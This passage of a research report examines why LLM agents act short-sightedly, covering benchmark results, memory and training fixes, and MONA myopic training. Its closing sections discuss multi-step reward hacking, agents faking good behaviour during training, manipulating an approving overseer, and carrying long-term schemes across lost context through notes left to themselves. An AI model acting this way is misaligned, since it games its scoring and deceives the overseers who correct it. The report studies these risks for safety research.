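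In one run, Argon successfully learned from an earlier decision. It covered two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10, it compared the two groups, saw that the exposed customers' orders had fallen by 40 to 50%, and covered those customers the same morning.

### Correct diagnoses that agents did not use

Most agents did not follow through like this. For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with what they did next.

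| What the agent wrote | Cases | Cases in which it acted accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| Its own short deliveries had reduced customers' orders | 69 runs | 12 covered all six customers within three days |
| A numerical forecast of demand for a product | 136 forecasts | 29 stocked at least 60% of the forecast |
| GPT-6 Astra should stock more of a product | 26 notes | 3 raised the order |
| GPT-6.1 Sol should stock more of a product | 24 notes | 5 raised the order |

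The 69 runs were among 323 in which customers reacted to short deliveries. An agent that covered every customer early would have had few short deliveries to learn from, so agents did not necessarily miss the connection in all the other runs. Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 runs but did not extend cover to every customer within three days in any of them, and exposed customers cut their orders by more than 80%. In another case, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days and planned a "modest increase" in its forecast. It kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

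Lost context alone does not explain these cases well. An agent that writes a correct diagnosis must have had the evidence for it, and it could have acted the same morning. The harness also shows the agent its notebook at the start of every later morning. In the 69 runs, however, the researchers counted a diagnosis if it appeared in either the notes or the agent's reasoning, and the reasoning disappears when the next morning's conversation begins. Some agents may therefore have made the diagnosis, put off acting and then lost it. This cannot explain the forecasts or the restocking notes, which were all in the notebook.

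The researchers also replayed the restocking cases and placed the orders that the notes had called for. This raised the business's net value for the quarter by 1.3 to 2.7% of sales, so the agents' inaction was a mistake rather than sensible caution. But because the replays placed the orders directly, they do not show why the agents had failed to do so.

### Why these failures do not establish discounting

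Steep discounting explains the stocking failures poorly. Fresh produce sells within days, while some suppliers allow 7 or 21 days to pay. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per day, revenue two days away keeps 90% of its weight, while a bill due in 21 days keeps only 34%. An agent that discounts this steeply would have a reason to buy more on credit, but all nine models bought 5 to 42% less than the fixed rule.

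Discounting is a more plausible explanation for the decision about cover, because the agent pays for emergency purchases now to keep its customers' orders later. In the Argon run, though, the exposed customers had cut their orders by almost half within ten days. At a γ of 0.95, discounting would change the choice only if the emergency purchase cost more than about 60% of the later loss.

An agent that diagnoses the problem might also fail to act because it lacks the cash for emergency purchases, underestimates the loss, or has the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues measured. SMB Bench cannot separate these explanations from discounting because it varies whether the customers react but not how soon.

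In some traces, the agent did not expect a loss. Grok 4.7 reviewed eight days of history, found no evidence that short deliveries reduced later orders, and decided to leave cover off until it saw some. That conclusion was right in the normal version but wrong in the customer-loss version, where the evidence would arrive only after the damage was done. The order records were available in both versions and the agent expected no loss, so neither deletion nor impatience explains the mistake.

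Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in one run. On day 33, it attributed falling orders to outside demand, and it did not turn on cover until day 71, when it recorded that orders had collapsed after short deliveries. For most of that time, its behaviour would have looked the same as steep discounting.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not settle the question, because most companies return a model-written summary instead of the original. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had explained in its notebook why it held back an order. None of the reasoning summaries for those decisions included the explanation. DeepSeek's unsummarised reasoning included it in 43 of 45 cases.

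### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to act on delayed consequences. They took old runs by stronger models, restored the business to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen continue to day 89 four times from each starting point. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

This reward avoids two sources of short-sightedness described earlier. It isn't discounted within a continuation, and the final profit includes a deduction for 28 days of reduced customer orders after the run.

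The researchers tested the model on a business that they had not used in training, with 12 runs before training and 12 after:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times it turned cover off, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The profit difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour is clearer. The trained model kept its customers covered more consistently, while its recognition of hidden demand barely changed. (That measure concerns lost walk-in sales. It does not show whether the model better understood how customers react to short deliveries.)

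Better memory is unlikely to explain the improvement, because both versions had the same notebook and records. The result also doesn't show that training made the model more patient. Both versions had instructions to cover every customer from the first morning and seldom switch cover off, and the trained model may have become better at following them.

The wording of those instructions also had a large effect. An earlier version of the prompt let agents drop cover when it was "clearly uneconomic". The researchers added that exception back to the final prompt and tested it on the business they had used to develop the prompt. Short deliveries averaged 456 kg per run with the exception. Without it, they averaged 8 kg for the untrained model and 16 kg for the trained one. The stricter version both ordered agents to keep cover on and explained that lost sales usually cost more than the emergency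 purchases, so it is unclear which part helped.

One of the untrained model's failures came from a wrong estimate. After a short delivery, a customer placed a normal order for onions. From this, the model apparently inferred that short deliveries did not affect later orders, and it compared only the immediate penalty with the cost of emergency purchases. It then turned off cover 31 times in two days. The resulting short deliveries added $4,177 to the deduction for lost customer orders. In the terms used earlier, the model had set L close to zero, so it would have made the wrong choice at any discount rate.

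Even the trained model spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of this spending happened when it could have bought the goods from wholesalers on credit. The prompt may have caused this seemingly short-sighted habit of paying 2.5 times the wholesale price almost every morning. It instructed the agent to hold no more of a product than it could sell before the shop marked the price down, which for many products was after two days. The agent held less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took about 1.3 days.

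## Which fix does each explanation support?

Fixes for lost context raise L, the loss the wholesaler's agent expects, and fixes for steep discounting raise D(30), the weight it gives that loss. Neither kind of fix can replace the other. An agent that never works out where the shortcut leads needs a third kind, such as the FLARE search method.

### Pinning and restating the warning

The simplest memory fix is to pin a fact, so that the harness puts it into every prompt and never truncates or summarises it. The harness can also restate the fact just before a decision. Of all the fixes for lost context, restating has the most direct evidence. It comes from Chen's tests of company rules and the simulated inbox, both of which used agents.

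In those tests, the experimenters knew in advance which sentence mattered. The wholesaler's harness would have to find one customer's threat in three weeks of email, and pinning every email would fill the context window. The harness could instead store threats and deadlines in each customer's record and load that record whenever the agent opens one of that customer's orders. This would avoid the problem with notes in Vending-Bench, where the agent had to remember that there was something to look up.

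### Deleting text by what depends on it

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, replace summaries with rules about which text to delete first. As it works, the agent labels each stretch of its history as exploration (such as reading files) or action (such as editing them), and lists the explorations each action relied on. When the prompt exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness deletes old actions first, because their results survive in the files. It can delete an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it. It never deletes the user's messages or the opening instructions.

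In the main test, an agent built on GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, in a single session of more than 80 million tokens. It completed 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% for agents that started each task in a fresh session. The tasks were independent, so the agent never needed anything from an earlier one. The result shows that one very long session did no harm, but it doesn't show that the harness kept the information needed for later decisions.

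A small case study comes closer to that question by comparing structured deletion with ordinary compaction on tasks that built on one another in three software projects. Structured deletion cost 23% less. In the Linux kernel project, compaction lost details of the first task that the second one needed, and the agent had to look them up again. But there was only one run of each kind, and the agent with structured deletion later got stuck in a loop until a person helped. With a tighter budget of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-reading material that the harness had deleted.

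In the wholesaler example, much depends on how the agent describes its explorations. The agent read the customer's email with a tool rather than receiving it as a message from the user, so the email belongs to an exploration and the harness may eventually delete it. Only the short description that the agent wrote when it closed that exploration would then remain. If that description is "read customer emails", the agent's context no longer includes the threat.

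### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

*Slipstream* keeps summaries but checks them. When the history grows too long, a model writes the summary while the agent continues working from the full text. Another language-model call, the judge, then compares the summary with the steps the agent has just taken. If those steps relied on a fact the summary omits, or followed a different plan, the harness repairs the summary before adopting it.

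Writing summaries in parallel and checking them with a judge model raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in software repair and by 1.3 to 4.6 points in web search, compared with unchecked summaries. These results came from two open models of 9 and 36 billion parameters. Tasks also finished 11.3 to 39.7% sooner, because the agent no longer had to wait for each summary. Parallel summaries without the judge gave most of the speedup but did not improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Most of that gain remained with judges of only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

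About 90% of the compaction failures in these tests were omissions, as in the wholesaler's case. However, the judge is given only the steps the agent takes while the summary is being written, an average of 2.1 in web search and 3.7 in software repair. Those steps are enough to catch an omission that causes trouble immediately, as most did. But the customer's threat matters weeks later. If the next four steps are routine orders for other customers, the judge finds no use of the email and accepts a summary that omits it. A harness could also check that every threat, deadline and prohibition in the old text appears in the summary. This would make summaries longer, and the check would still need testing.

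### Memory that only the model can use

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inserts up to 4,096 "soft tokens" after the summary. These are vectors that take up places in the prompt but don't correspond to words. A separate network produces them from the full history. That network is trained to make the agent's model continue as it would have with the full history, while the agent's model stays unchanged.

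| Model and test | Score, summary only | Score with soft tokens | Repeated tool outputs | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, command line | 71.9 | 76.4 | −18% | −39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, web search | 74.0 | 77.0 | −30% | −50% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, command line | 84.3 | 87.6 | −28% | −25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, web search | 84.9 | 89.0 | −30% | −28% |

Each row comes from one run per condition, and the command-line gains amount to four and three tasks out of 89. The results on two other benchmarks are firmer because the researchers ran each five times. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 35.5 to 45.3 on business workflows and from 33.4 to 41.0 on professional tasks.

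The agents could search their full history in both conditions, so access to an archive was not enough to prevent the repeated work. Lengthening the summary did not help either in a test of answering questions from long document collections. The score stayed at 39.8, while the same number of soft tokens raised it to 43.4, level with the score using the full documents.

Developers can't read soft tokens to check whether a warning survived, and training them requires access to the model's internals. The published costs also leave out the memory network. That network learns from the agent's next response after each summary, so, like Slipstream's judge, it may favour facts the agent needs soon.

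### Making later losses count for more

If steep discounting comes from training, the direct fix is to change the training. The wholesaler's agent will ship in full only if γ is above 0.964 per day, or about 0.9991 per call at 40 calls a day. Episodes must also run past the day of the loss, or the final score must deduct an estimate of later losses, as Bansal and colleagues did.

The drawback is that the agent must learn from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a Linux terminal on tasks that can take 300 or more turns. The first attempt rewarded only complete success and never improved on the starting model. A later attempt gave credit for each automated check that the agent's work passed, all of it at the end of the task, and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from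 49.4% to 64.0%. The two attempts differed in other ways, so the change in reward may not explain the whole improvement. Still, giving partial credit at the end is a useful design, because it gives the agent more to learn from without offering it a small early reward.

How training distributed credit also mattered. When Yang and colleagues gave every token in an attempt the same credit, the score was 51.7% at both points they measured. The successful version used a second network that estimates the reward still to come. *Coverage, Not Targeting* found that equal credit worked better than rules of thumb, but it did not compare equal credit with a learned estimate on tasks this long.

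A training system can also shorten an agent's horizon without discounting the future. To save time, Yang and colleagues launched more attempts than they needed and cancelled the slowest, 48 of 561 in one step. The agent learns nothing from cancelled attempts, so it learns less from the longest tasks.

Prompting takes less work, but its effect varies widely between models. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested 12 models by telling them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented before a questionnaire about small sums of money. The instruction could shift the estimated discount factor by at most 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to that. GPT-4o misread the instruction and discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may respond better.

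Specific instructions have worked better in some cases, such as the eight-month deadline in the investment prompt and, among agents, the strict instruction in SMB Bench to keep customers covered. But a rule that strict makes the agent pay for emergency stock even when a short delivery would do no harm.

Steering can change a model's answers much more. At the strongest setting, Mráz and Shenk increased how often Qwen3-32B chose the later sum from 54.7% to 80.4% of questions. The effect was largest at long delays. For a ten-year wait, the sum needed for the model to choose waiting was over 56 times as large when they steered it towards the short term as when they steered it towards the long term.

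They also had the steered model write 180 travel plans. Moderate steering towards the long term helped the plans pass more common-sense checks. The strongest setting, which changes patience most, made the plans worse, so it is a poor one to deploy. The model wrote each plan in a single answer with its reasoning switched off, and the study did not compare steering with a plain instruction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested their steering only on short prompts, so neither study shows how steering would affect an agent over weeks of work.

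### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, the requested summaries were too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of their attempts ran out of time.

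A team that looked only at the turn count might have concluded that the agent was wasting steps and added a penalty for long attempts. Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty would not have fixed the memory failure. It could also have made matters worse, because an agent that has lost the customer's email can sometimes recover it by searching its mailbox, and a length penalty would discourage the search.

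Training on the right reward can also hide a memory failure. Suppose half of the wholesaler's customers don't mind a short delivery, but one to any of the others leads to a $300 loss, and the agent has lost the emails that show which customers are which.

| What the agent does | Average result per decision |
|---|---|
| Ships short to everyone | −$50 |
| Ships in full to everyone, after training on the later losses | $0 |
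| Ships short only to customers who don't mind, with the emails restored | +$50 |

Training would remove the short-sighted behaviour and recover only half of the money. The developer might then stop looking for the other half.

The opposite mistake is to give a larger context window to an agent that steeply discounts the future. The agent would remember the threat but still ship less than was ordered, and each call would cost more.

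### When developers want a short-sighted agent

Some safety researchers want to limit how far ahead training makes an agent plan. They worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Some hacks take several steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method aimed at these hacks, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

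Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it with something closer to

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how good the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. Later rewards do not feed back to earlier actions.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent could spend $20 today on refiling complaints where the scoring program doesn't check, and that this would add $500 to its score next month. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the refiling with $480, so the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in the refiling gives it no approval. The credit is then −$20, so the agent doesn't learn to do it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the refiling as the start of a cheat.

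An agent trained this way doesn't have to act short-sightedly, because the overseer can supply the foresight. If the overseer has read the customer's email and deducts $300 for the short shipment, the credit is 100 − 300 = −$200, and the agent learns to ship in full. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict. If the overseer has lost the email, its approval will be as short-sighted as the agent's choice was.

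In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training caused, without having to detect it or use extra information. But the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its first step. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that earns reward in a single step.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces one of the original experiments, stresses a problem that Farquhar and colleagues had left open. The guarantee may weaken as the approval depends more on results the agent has achieved. In the extreme case, the overseer waits a month, sees the extra $500 and sets the approval for the refiling at that amount. The credit is then $480 again, as in ordinary training.

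### Why a short horizon may not rule out deception

*Open Problems with Myopia* examines the stricter idea of an agent that cares only about the current time step (γ = 0 in this report's terms). The hope is that such an agent would not fake good behavior during training to pursue other goals later, since that means giving up reward now for reward later. The post tests this hope with a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. A safe agent would always press it, but the post gives several reasons why a myopic agent might not.

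If agents at different times reason alike, each may expect its predecessor to choose as it does. Pressing then means that everyone presses and each gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if nobody presses. An agent that cares only about its own episode therefore has a reason not to press.

Uncertainty about the time has a similar effect. Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains. A real agent might be unsure whether it is still in training.

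An agent's myopic goal can also be harmful, such as never pressing the button. The post points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner can explain any behaviour. So knowing that an agent is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe.

The first two objections require unusual reasoning about copies and simulations, and a commenter on the post argues that current training methods discourage some of it. The commenter says a reward-seeking agent learns not to cooperate with its copies if training includes chances to do so, but still worries about agents that are unsure where they are. The more practical objection to MONA is that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking, because a language model can already plan ahead before this training begins and short-horizon rewards may leave that ability in place. According to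 the post, an agent rewarded for approval also has a reason to manipulate the person who gives it, and could do so with a single persuasive message.

### Which kind of short-sightedness would last

If short-sightedness offers some protection, its cause affects how long that protection lasts. Lost context is a weak safeguard because every memory fix described above is meant to prevent it. REMORY does this without changing the model's weights, so an update to the harness alone could make an earlier safety test of the agent out of date.

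Lost context is also a poor safeguard against long-term schemes, because it removes only the agent's knowledge of the past. A patient agent with a 20-turn window can still start a scheme that takes a month to produce results. It can leave itself notes or work out the same plan again from the files, as Semenov and Dorofeev's agents recovered deleted material by re-reading it. The scheme would fail only if it depended on a detail the agent could not recover.

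| Change | Agent that loses context | Agent that discounts steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Longer window or better memory | Usually stops being short-sighted | Stays short-sighted, if it discounts by the calendar |
| Much larger later payoff, stated in the current prompt | Pursues it | Pursues it if the payoff is large enough, unless γ is 0 |
| Steering towards the long term | Little change | May become patient |
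| Training on rewards at the end of long tasks | Still loses the text | May become patient |

Better memory would do less to fix short-sightedness caused by discounting than by lost context, with two exceptions. First, an agent that discounts steeply will still find a large enough delayed payoff worth pursuing. At a γ of 0.95 per day, a scheme that costs $100 today is worthwhile if it pays more than $466 in thirty days. Second, if the agent discounts per call, better memory can make it more patient by cutting out repeated work. At a γ of 0.99 per call, a payoff 100 calls away keeps 37% of its weight, but if the agent can reach it in 70 calls, it keeps 49%.

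Retraining is the larger threat to a discount rate. Developers have commercial reasons to train agents on long tasks with rewards at the end, as Yang and colleagues did, and such training favours patience. It could plausibly remove a discount rate, but none of the work described here tested this. A direct test would train an agent with MONA, retrain it on end-of-task rewards, and measure after each stage how large a later payoff has to be before the agent gives up $100 today.
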